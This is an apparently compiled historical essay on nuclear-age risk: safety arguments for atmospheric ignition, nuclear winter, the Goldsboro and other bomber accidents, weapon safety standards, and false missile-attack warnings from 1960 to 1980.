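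Ord sees Bravo as a reason to doubt the ignition check. Bravo's designers had worked on the yield for longer, with more knowledge of fusion than anyone had in 1942, and still got it badly wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because the yield was a best estimate while the ignition calculation assumed the worst at each step. A threefold error would not have changed the conclusion that a 1945 bomb could not ignite the air. But the Bravo designers had left out a reaction, and a safety margin offers less protection against something the calculation leaves out. The LA-602 physicists did look for such gaps, checking whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans, or particles from the first reactions, could keep the burning going.

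### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* turns this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can supply only P(X|A), since it assumes that its own reasoning is correct.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

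A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, that took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. The accelerator had run for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety case. They fixed the gap, and the estimated risk remained tiny.

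The main objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Keeping the other numbers fixed shows how much depends on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

A critic can therefore get almost any answer by choosing this number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, replies that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but it does not make the guess any better. The formula is more useful for identifying extremely small probability estimates that should not be trusted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist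 put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below one in 10⁴⁰. Nearly all of the actual risk, however small, comes from the chance that the underlying physics is wrong.

The same applies to the ignition of the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe thought the public's fascination with the subject was nonsense. Whatever Compton said, no calculation from 1942 could have established a probability that low, because the chance that the physicists had missed something was surely larger.

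Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that if one fails another may still hold. LA-602 did this to some extent, arguing that losses always exceed gains, that no foreseeable bomb could heat enough air, and that in a very large fireball the electrons would lose still more energy to the radiation around them. These arguments came from the same three people and relied on much of the same physics, so they gave less protection than three separate studies would have.

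### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, code-named Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, about 300 street lights went out, burglar alarms rang and a telephone link failed. The cause was an electromagnetic pulse, a short, powerful burst of radio energy. Gamma rays from the bomb had knocked electrons out of atoms in the upper air, and the electrons radiated as the earth's magnetic field bent their paths. From that height, the pulse could reach everything within sight of the explosion.

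Fermi predicted an electromagnetic pulse before the first nuclear test in 1945, and the crews shielded their instrument cables against it. But the pulse from Starfish Prime was so much stronger than expected that it drove many instruments off their scales. The explosion also trapped electrons in the earth's magnetic field, and at least half a dozen satellites failed over the following months.

A pulse that could damage electrical equipment across a continent threatened the communications a president would need to order an attack or call one off. Soviet high-altitude tests over Kazakhstan that October damaged long telephone lines. The 1963 test ban then ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere and in space, so their scientists had only a few high-altitude explosions to learn from.

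### Why planners left out fire

Planners working on SIOP-62 left fire out of their damage calculations, although much of Hiroshima had burned down. They had some data on fire from a 1951 test in Nevada, where a bomb of about 31 kilotons ignited dry forest material nearly five kilometres away.

Larger bombs make the omission more serious. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, while the distance at which heat can start fires in clear air grows roughly with the square root. A bomb with a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb therefore does the same blast damage about 10 times as far away, but can start fires about 30 times as far away, or less in haze or cloud. Planners kept using a method that had suited atomic bombs when they moved to hydrogen bombs, whose fires could destroy a larger area than their blast.

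Sociologist Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) traces the omission of fire damage to habit and organization. Air Force analysts had learned to calculate blast damage in the Second World War and kept improving those methods, while fire research got less money and attention. Fire damage is also harder to predict than blast damage because it depends on the weather and on what a city contains. In the early 1960s, Rogers and Miller wrote a review for the Office of Civil Defense of what researchers knew about how fires start and spread. The office added a note that the threat needed further evaluation.

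Planners could call leaving out fire conservative, because a target that blast was sure to destroy did not also need to burn. Ord points out that "conservative" has two conflicting meanings. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Leaving out fire was conservative for an officer who had to guarantee that a factory was destroyed, but not for a president who wanted to know how many people would die, because it underestimated the deaths. It also made the plan seem to need more bombs.

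### Nuclear winter

Until 1982, nobody had seriously calculated what the smoke from hundreds of burning cities would do to the climate. That year the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon predicted freezing temperatures far from the war, an effect they called nuclear winter. The total yield of the American arsenal had peaked more than twenty years earlier.

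The effect depends on how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes out most soot within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometres up, there is almost no rain and soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles and the air around them, which lifts them higher. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, finds large uncertainties at every stage, from what would burn to how governments and food markets would react. These uncertainties accumulate from one stage to the next. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its task excluded radioactive fallout.

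Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Critics point to Kuwait in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke could disrupt the Asian monsoon, but the smoke stayed below about 6,100 metres and its effects were regional (Андреев, 2026, *"Опасения подтверждаются". Два слова в старом бортжурнале напугали ученых*). Sagan's forecast was wrong, but separate oil fires are a poor model of a city burning all at once.

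Two pieces of evidence support the opposite conclusion. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, much as the nuclear-winter models predicted, according to the magazine Eos. More recently, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how David Romps and colleagues estimated the minimum height of the Hiroshima cloud from the bomber's flight log. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 750 kilometres away. A military memorandum records that haze, not the curve of the earth, had hidden the cloud. The researchers calculated, allowing for the way air bends light, that the cloud had to be at least 11.3 kilometres high to remain above the horizon, with 95 percent confidence.

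That result makes it harder to argue that smoke from a burning city always stays low. However, it depends on the crew having judged the haze correctly, and it gives the height of the cloud's top but not the amount of soot there. Nagasaki, bombed three days later, had no firestorm.

Estimates of the total soot vary just as widely. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Most studies of such a war assume 150 million tonnes reach the upper atmosphere. Cheung and colleagues modelled much smaller amounts. In their model, 12 million tonnes made the world about 0.4°C warmer on average in the first northern summer, before a long cooling set in. Six to fifteen years after the war, the world was about 0.2°C cooler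 than normal with 12 million tonnes and 0.6°C cooler with 24 million, so doubling the soot roughly tripled the lasting effect. At the other extreme, some studies of a war between the United States and Russia find cooling as great as in the last ice age.

The dispute also follows institutional lines. Andrew Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe effects, while those at the nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt them. In the 1980s Teller, who had raised the alarm about the atmosphere in 1942, led the doubters and called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting an effect that would make a nuclear first strike suicidal. But many of the university scientists want to weaken the case for such a strike, so the technical arguments are a better guide than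 motives. A 2018 Los Alamos simulation supported the sceptics by finding that little soot reached the stratosphere, but it left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Other modellers have since found that plumes need this heat to rise that far.

Later work has moderated the most extreme predictions of 1983, and a war today would involve far fewer warheads than those studies assumed. But a severe effect on harvests remains a serious possibility, and governments have done little to reduce the uncertainty. Ross notes that the Defense Department's assessments have covered only immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. In the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon writes that nobody has taken measurements of smoke from burning buildings that would help show what it contains, and that no federal agency has a research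 programme on the subject. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

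## Accidents with weapons

In 1958, the Joint Chiefs and Eisenhower's briefing officer dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation as negligible. They assumed that a weapon's controls would work and that crews would follow the rules, but engineers at Sandia were already finding faults in some of those controls. Less than three years later, two hydrogen bombs fell on farmland in North Carolina.

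### What the engineers knew

Carl Carlson drafted the 1959 Sandia study that described safety as "playing percentages". He began by collecting records of past accidents. Stevens (2001) writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Carlson found little data and no clear understanding of what had happened in each case. The armed services also had no regular way to report new accidents to Sandia.

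Carlson put the chance of a weapon going off by itself, without human error, at one in 100 million. He worried more about how easily a crew could arm one. Almost every bomber used the same control box, and two simple movements of its switches would arm a bomb. Sandia designed a better box, but the services at first declined to pay for it. By 1959 SAC's bombers were getting the new box and a second switch elsewhere in the aircraft, so that two people had to agree to arm a bomb.

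The Atomic Energy Commission did not know that the Strategic Air Command had been keeping bombers on ground alert with the cores of their older bombs already loaded into a mechanism that could insert them automatically. It found out only when the mechanism began to malfunction. In January 1958, an Air Force safety group warned that anyone who understood a warhead's circuits could detonate it with a little equipment and time, so guards were the main protection. Around then, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory visited a military site and saw a technician testing a warhead's connector with a voltmeter, apparently without permission.

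Weaver cites a Defense Department study that estimated a one-in-10-million chance that a stored weapon would explode by accident during its lifetime. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, the study put the chance of an accidental explosion in any decade at one in five for hydrogen bombs and treated one as certain for atomic bombs. These figures were guesses too, but they show that not everyone in the Pentagon shared the confidence of the 1958 briefing.

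### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

On 15 January 1961 the US Strategic Air Command doubled its airborne alert to twelve flights a day. Nine days later, a tanker crew refuelling a B-52 on one of these flights saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The bomber lost about 17 tonnes of fuel in two or three minutes and headed for its base near Goldsboro. On the approach the pilots lost control, and the commander ordered everyone out. Five of the eight crew members survived. They reported that all the bomb switches were at "safe" when they left the aircraft.

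The aircraft carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons. To use one in war, the crew had to pull its safing pins with a lanyard from the cockpit and send a 28-volt signal to turn the arm/safe switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm".

The remaining steps were automatic. As the bomb left the aircraft, arming rods slid out of it and triggered a small generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. A pressure switch sensed the fall and passed the battery's current to the arm/safe switch. If that switch was set to "arm", the current operated another switch that connected the firing unit to a high-voltage battery. When the timer ran out, it started this second battery. When the nose hit the ground, a contact in it signaled the firing unit to set off the detonators.

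H. D. Bickelman of Sandia flew to the site that day. His *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) recorded the state of the main parts. The table adds a few details from the official observer's report.

| Part | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Low-voltage battery | Started | Started |
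| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12–15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Showed "arm", but the contacts had not moved |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Did not start |
| Firing unit | Not charged | Not charged |
| Contact in the nose | Crushed | Crushed |

As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the lanyards much as the crew would have. Bomb 1 went through nearly the whole sequence for a deliberate drop. It came down by parachute, and its nose sank about 45 centimetres into the soil. The impact should have fired the bomb, but the arm/safe switch was still at "safe" and had kept the firing unit from charging.

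Bomb 2 left the aircraft later, and Bickelman estimated from its timer that it fell from 600 to 900 metres. It hit the ground at high speed and broke apart in deep mud. After days of digging, the disposal team found the bomb's arm/safe switch. Lieutenant Jack ReVelle, who was there, recalled half a century later that his sergeant told him the switch was on "arm".

Sandia took the switch apart and found that the impact had turned its indicator to "arm" but had also torn the rotating contacts away from the shaft that moves them, so the switch had never closed the circuit. Bomb 2 could not have exploded even with a working switch at "arm", because the timer had not run long enough to start the high-voltage battery. Bomb 2 was further from exploding than the other bomb, whose switch was in the correct position.

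### Two verdicts on the same evidence

Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner" and that the arm/safe switch, "the primary safing device", had prevented the first bomb from firing. A more detailed Sandia analysis from the same month also found that the switch had worked as designed, but it was more critical of the pins. According to the National Security Archive, its two engineers were worried about the lanyards and wanted every bomb of this family on airborne alert quickly modified to remove them.

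In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident while correcting a popular account of it. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) quotes his conclusion that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role". Only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit while an aircraft was breaking up could send 28 volts to that switch and arm the bomb.

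Jones and the 1961 engineers agreed about what each part had done. Bickelman asked whether the parts had behaved as designed, while Jones asked whether the design was good enough for a bomb that was routinely carried in the air. Jones's question matters more for safety, and later evidence supports his answer. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" where someone or something had operated this kind of switch by mistake. If the switch on bomb 1 had been operated by mistake before the break-up, the bomb would have exploded with its full yield. The film does not give the number of flights behind those incidents, so we cannot calculate a probability from them.

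In January 1963, McNamara argued against giving the NATO commander in Europe advance permission to use nuclear weapons, partly because of the danger of accidents. He described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. In the North Carolina case, he was loosely describing Goldsboro, where a switch had stayed open. The Texas case was probably the 1958 crash of a B-47 bomber near Abilene, in which a bomb's high explosive detonated without a nuclear yield.

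Popular accounts of the Goldsboro accident get many details wrong. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives the yield as 24 megatons, an error dating from a 1962 book. It also reports Jones as saying that two of the four safety mechanisms did not work in the air, but he said this of only one, and added that the aircraft's break-up had made two others ineffective. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* includes an early account that describes the bombs as having no nuclear capsule, but the same page carries a correction that they were most likely sealed-pit weapons. Wellerstein finds that people often confuse Goldsboro with a 1958 accident off the coast of Georgia, where the lost bomb may have had no core.

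Specialists have made mistakes too. A 1987 Sandia review stated that the high explosive in bomb 2 had detonated. The first people at the crater had thought so, but the diggers later found the explosive broken up and undetonated. In 2014 the National Security Archive named the wrong bomb as the closer call, then corrected the error after hearing from Schlosser.

### Why four safety devices were not four

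The devices at Goldsboro were meant to back each other up, but most of them responded to the same event. The arming rods, the pressure switch and the timer detected in different ways whether the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling. It was falling, so they worked correctly and helped to arm it. Only the pins and the arm/safe switch depended on what the crew intended, and the aircraft's break-up pulled the pins.

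Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event defeats several safeguards together. Suppose a bomb has two safety devices, and each fails in one crash out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both devices fail in one crash out of a million. Now suppose that one crash in 10,000 is violent enough to break both. The chance of losing both is then slightly more than one in 10,000, about a hundred times higher. A third device hardly helps if the same violent crash would break it too. The designers would do better to find a device that survives such a crash.

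A modification to the Mark 39 shows how hard this is. In January 1960, a year before Goldsboro, officials approved a new arm/safe switch that would keep even the low-voltage battery from starting while set to "safe". The modification kits were on their way to the Air Force, but neither Goldsboro bomb had one. After the crash, according to Stevens, the Air Force took the unmodified bombs off alert until crews had fitted the new switch. A few weeks later another B-52 crashed, near Yuba City, California, with two modified bombs aboard. The low-voltage battery in one of them started anyway. Investigators thought that the impact had triggered the generator and that a damaged cable had let the generator's pulse bypass the new switch.

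That October, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) updated the 1959 study. Its view of equipment malfunctions was the opposite of the Joint Chiefs' in 1958. The National Security Archive quotes its statement that such malfunctions were "never assumed to be negligible".

### Palomares and Thule

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits Kennedy with cutting SAC's alert activity after Goldsboro. But SAC was still sending up twelve armed bombers a day in late 1962, and officials learned more about the risks from two later crashes.

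On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven men. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. Searchers found one largely intact on land and recovered another from the sea in April. The high explosive in the other two detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. (The National Security Archive counts three such explosions, which is inconsistent with the recovery of two of the four bombs.) American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States.

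Lewis Strauss had warned of this kind of contamination eight years earlier. In 1958 a joint military and AEC board had limited how much plutonium could be stored in one place, so that if all the explosive there went off together, a person at a fence 600 metres away could expect a radiation dose of no more than 15 rem. The rule applied to fenced and guarded storage sites, not to the villages that the bombers flew over. Palomares also showed that secrecy could hurt the government after an accident. Air Force press officers, under orders not to confirm that a nuclear weapon was missing, talked about "the thing that is not a bomb".

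On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed on sea ice about seven miles from the American base at Thule, Greenland. One crew member died. The high explosive in all four bombs went off, and workers removed some 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and wreckage. A piece of uranium from one of the bombs was never found.

Thule had a large radar station for detecting missiles, and SAC kept a B-52 overhead at all hours. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and if one had exploded over the base, SAC would have lost the station and the bomber at once, which would have looked like an attack. SAC ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, seven years after Goldsboro, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes. That removed the most dangerous exposure without any new equipment,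 although bombers carrying hydrogen bombs remained on ground alert.

### One-point safety and its limits

The high explosive did not produce a nuclear yield in any of these crashes. That was partly due to one-point safety, which designers could not assume a weapon would have. In early 1958 the AEC cancelled the warhead it had planned for the first intercontinental missiles, after nuclear tests showed a safety problem.

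One early remedy for accidental detonation was a mechanical safing device inside the nuclear part of the warhead. The first of these had a spring-driven motor. In the oxygen-free atmosphere of the sealed warhead, metal surfaces that had slid easily in development tests became harder to move. The motor was too weak to turn them, so the weapon could not have detonated even when intended. Sandia had to pay for a costly repair, and Stevens writes that the Navy did not soon forgive the mistake.

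One-point safety also covers only one weapon at a time. In 1960 Los Alamos found that for some designs, one bomb exploding could cause a nuclear yield in the bombs beside it on an aircraft or in storage. Engineers called this the "popcorn" effect. The issue came up again in 1975, when a letter to the AEC warned that "there may be a problem".

Wellerstein points out that the firing circuit in bomb 1 at Goldsboro would have fired all the detonators together, exactly as it would in war, and that one-point safety would not have stopped it. People who doubt that the accident was dangerous often overlook this when they argue that an implosion bomb cannot go off by accident because its explosive has to fire at many points at the same time.

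### A standard of one in a million

The accidents at Palomares and Thule led to a review of what level of safety was acceptable. Until then, some agencies had calculated the chance of an explosion given that an accident had occurred, while others had included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered one year or a weapon's lifetime.

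The National Security Archive, drawing on the 1987 Sandia review, describes the new standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons. Weaver quotes the criteria that Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior atomic energy official, set in 1968. They allow each weapon a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding during its lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance in each accident. They also require that if the high explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear detonation be below one in a million.

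The two versions roughly agree for normal conditions. If 10,000 weapons each have a one-in-a-billion lifetime risk, the total risk is one in 100,000, or one in two million a year over 20 years. For accidents, the versions agree only if about one weapon a year is in an accident. The bombers at Palomares and Thule carried four bombs each, so a year with one such crash would carry a risk of four in a million even if every bomb met the standard.

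Nor could anyone show from experience that existing weapons met the one-in-a-million standard. By Sandia's count, 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire without a nuclear detonation. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is consistent with a chance of nuclear detonation as high as 12 percent in each fire. Showing that the chance was no higher than one in a million would take about three million such fires without a nuclear detonation.

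Sandia's new safety department therefore began to study how parts fail. It burned and crushed circuit boards and found that insulation could melt and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers concluded that the firing parts needed a sealed barrier with only one path through. A "strong link" blocks that path until it receives a complicated signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the bomb needs to detonate, designed to fail in a fire before the barrier does. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* explains that no other power source in the aircraft could arm a bomb built this way, whereas any stray 28-volt current might have turned the switch at Goldsboro. Designers could then combine two separate systems, each trusted to have no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, to reduce the combined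 chance to one in a million. But Weaver cautions that multiplying these odds works only if the systems are independent, and that independence is harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

### The urgent list, and Damascus

The new design did not make the thousands of weapons already in service any safer. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the AEC that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft should be refitted or retired. Stevens recalled that the response was "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's engineers showed officials a board of burned and crushed parts, some were furious. One was Donald Cotter, who had pushed for better safety switches at Sandia in the 1950s and was now responsible for nuclear weapons at the Pentagon.

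A formal review of the stockpile then found that nobody could predict at what point certain accidents would cause a nuclear detonation, or even show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Taken at face value, this was a reason to replace the whole stockpile. Senior officials instead decided to commission more studies and improve safety gradually as new weapons arrived, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation.

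Sandia's engineers thought this too relaxed and ranked the weapons by risk. Four types needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air-defence missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The bombs in the Thule crash were B28s. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some changes, but the 1987 review still listed all four types as a concern.

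The officials had some reasons for keeping the weapons. Refitting them was expensive and would have taken them off alert, moving thousands of them to a factory carried its own risk, and new designs were on the way. But the absence of an explosion was weak evidence that the weapons were safe, as the 23 fires show. The Pentagon could also have taken the four types off alert while it waited for better ones, much as the Air Force had done with the unmodified Mark 39s in 1961. It kept them on alert because the war plans called for assembled weapons ready to use.

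In September 1980 a repairman doing routine maintenance on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about 21 metres, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring others. The explosion threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, and searchers recovered it intact. The warhead used the same basic nuclear design as the B53 bomb, which Sandia had put on its urgent list a few years earlier.

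## False warnings of attack

In October 1960, the first American missile-detection radar station falsely reported an attack within days of starting operation. By 1979 the United States had added satellites and far better computers, but four false warnings of a mass attack followed in seven months.

### From the sensor to the president

After the last of these alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a chain that began with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile once it rose above the horizon. Because the two methods rely on different physics, the same thing is unlikely to cause a false reading in both.

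Most of the data went to computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to SAC headquarters, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and some coastal radars also sent data directly to all four command posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data.

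When the data looked odd, the duty officers held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined a threat assessment conference, and airborne command posts could take off. Only the last level, a missile attack conference, included the president. SAC's duty officer could order bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for any of these calls.

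The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the warning each type of sensor could provide:

| Sensor | In use from | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Northern radars, such as the one at Thule in Greenland | 1960 | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars watching for submarine missiles | Mid-to-late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites | Early 1970s | 25 to 30 minutes |

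Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff in this period and later became defense secretary, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes of this time.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar on the West Coast had indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but held off because no second radar confirmed the track. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom noted that the White House could have put the president on the line instantly but would have had only uncertain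 data to give him.

### The moon over Thule, and a dead line

On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. The radar's designers had expected echoes from a few thousand kilometres away, which return within a few hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and the computer matched it to a more recent pulse and calculated a much shorter distance.

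A 1975 official history published by the National Security Archive confirms the moon echoes and says that officers quickly understood the report was false. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) adds that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for a United Nations meeting, which gave the officers good reason to doubt it.

Popular accounts add a good deal to the documented event. Commonplace Facts (2025) describes nearly a thousand missiles on the screen and a Canadian officer, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, deciding whether to start a third world war. But Slemon was deputy commander of NORAD, which ran the air defences, while SAC held the bombers and missiles that would have retaliated. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace-movement chronology, repeats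 a story from a popular book in which crews fuelled missiles and "fingers were definitely placed on buttons" for twenty minutes. That story misidentifies the radar as White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska. The documented event was alarming, but nothing in the public record shows that it brought a launch close.

On 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost its lines to the warning radar at Thule and to NORAD at the same time. SAC's officers had to treat the silence as a possible sign of war, since an attacker would want to destroy the radar first. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. According to the usual account, the crew of a B-52 near Thule then reported that the base was still there. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. This was a common-cause failure like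 the one in the bombs at Goldsboro ten months earlier. There is less published evidence for this incident than for the later alarms. Retellings often say that SAC also lost contact with a warning radar in England, but that radar did not begin operating until 1963.

### Test data in the live system

More false alarms came during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. By the 1970s the Air Force had a second type of sensor to check the radars against, but the alarm of 9 November 1979 started in the computers that processed the sensor data. That morning, screens at all four command posts showed what looked like a full Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

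Duty officers at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had doubts within a minute, because the sensors that fed them directly showed no attack. In a report that Odom (1979) forwarded with his memo *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers had ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes after the test data first appeared.

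By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in making the system look good, but he had the records and was writing within days. Missile crews may still have known something was wrong, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that their launch centres received a preliminary warning.

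The false warning came from a test of software that simulated an attack, not from a technician loading the wrong tape, as press reports said. The simulation got into the live display by a route that NORAD could not reproduce, and four months later NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person or a computer was at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, officials approved one in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

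The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign, and Washington replied that it was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had a fair point and that American officials had grown complacent. Soviet officers could have seen American aircraft taking off and raised their own alert, which American officers would then have seen.

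### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were open, so that a dead line would no longer go unexplained, as one had in 1961. But the message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. In May 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took action. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the longer alarm of 3 June from declassified papers. At 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty officer ordered crews to start their engines. NORAD said that no sensor had detected anything,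 and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. SAC's screen then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, although by then every command post believed that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, and the conference in fact escalated the incident. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post in response, and the plane stayed up for hours. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

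Engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A program NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to stop it. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

The pattern of errors pointed investigators to the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD's own screens had shown no errors, while the other posts saw different numbers at different times, many made up of 2s and 0s. But the proof was incomplete. Brown reported in July that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A single stray 2 also does not explain the 9,000 missiles that the backup centre had seen on 28 May.

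NORAD had been unable to see its outgoing messages, so engineers added a display of them. They also changed the format of the line check so that it no longer included a missile count. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

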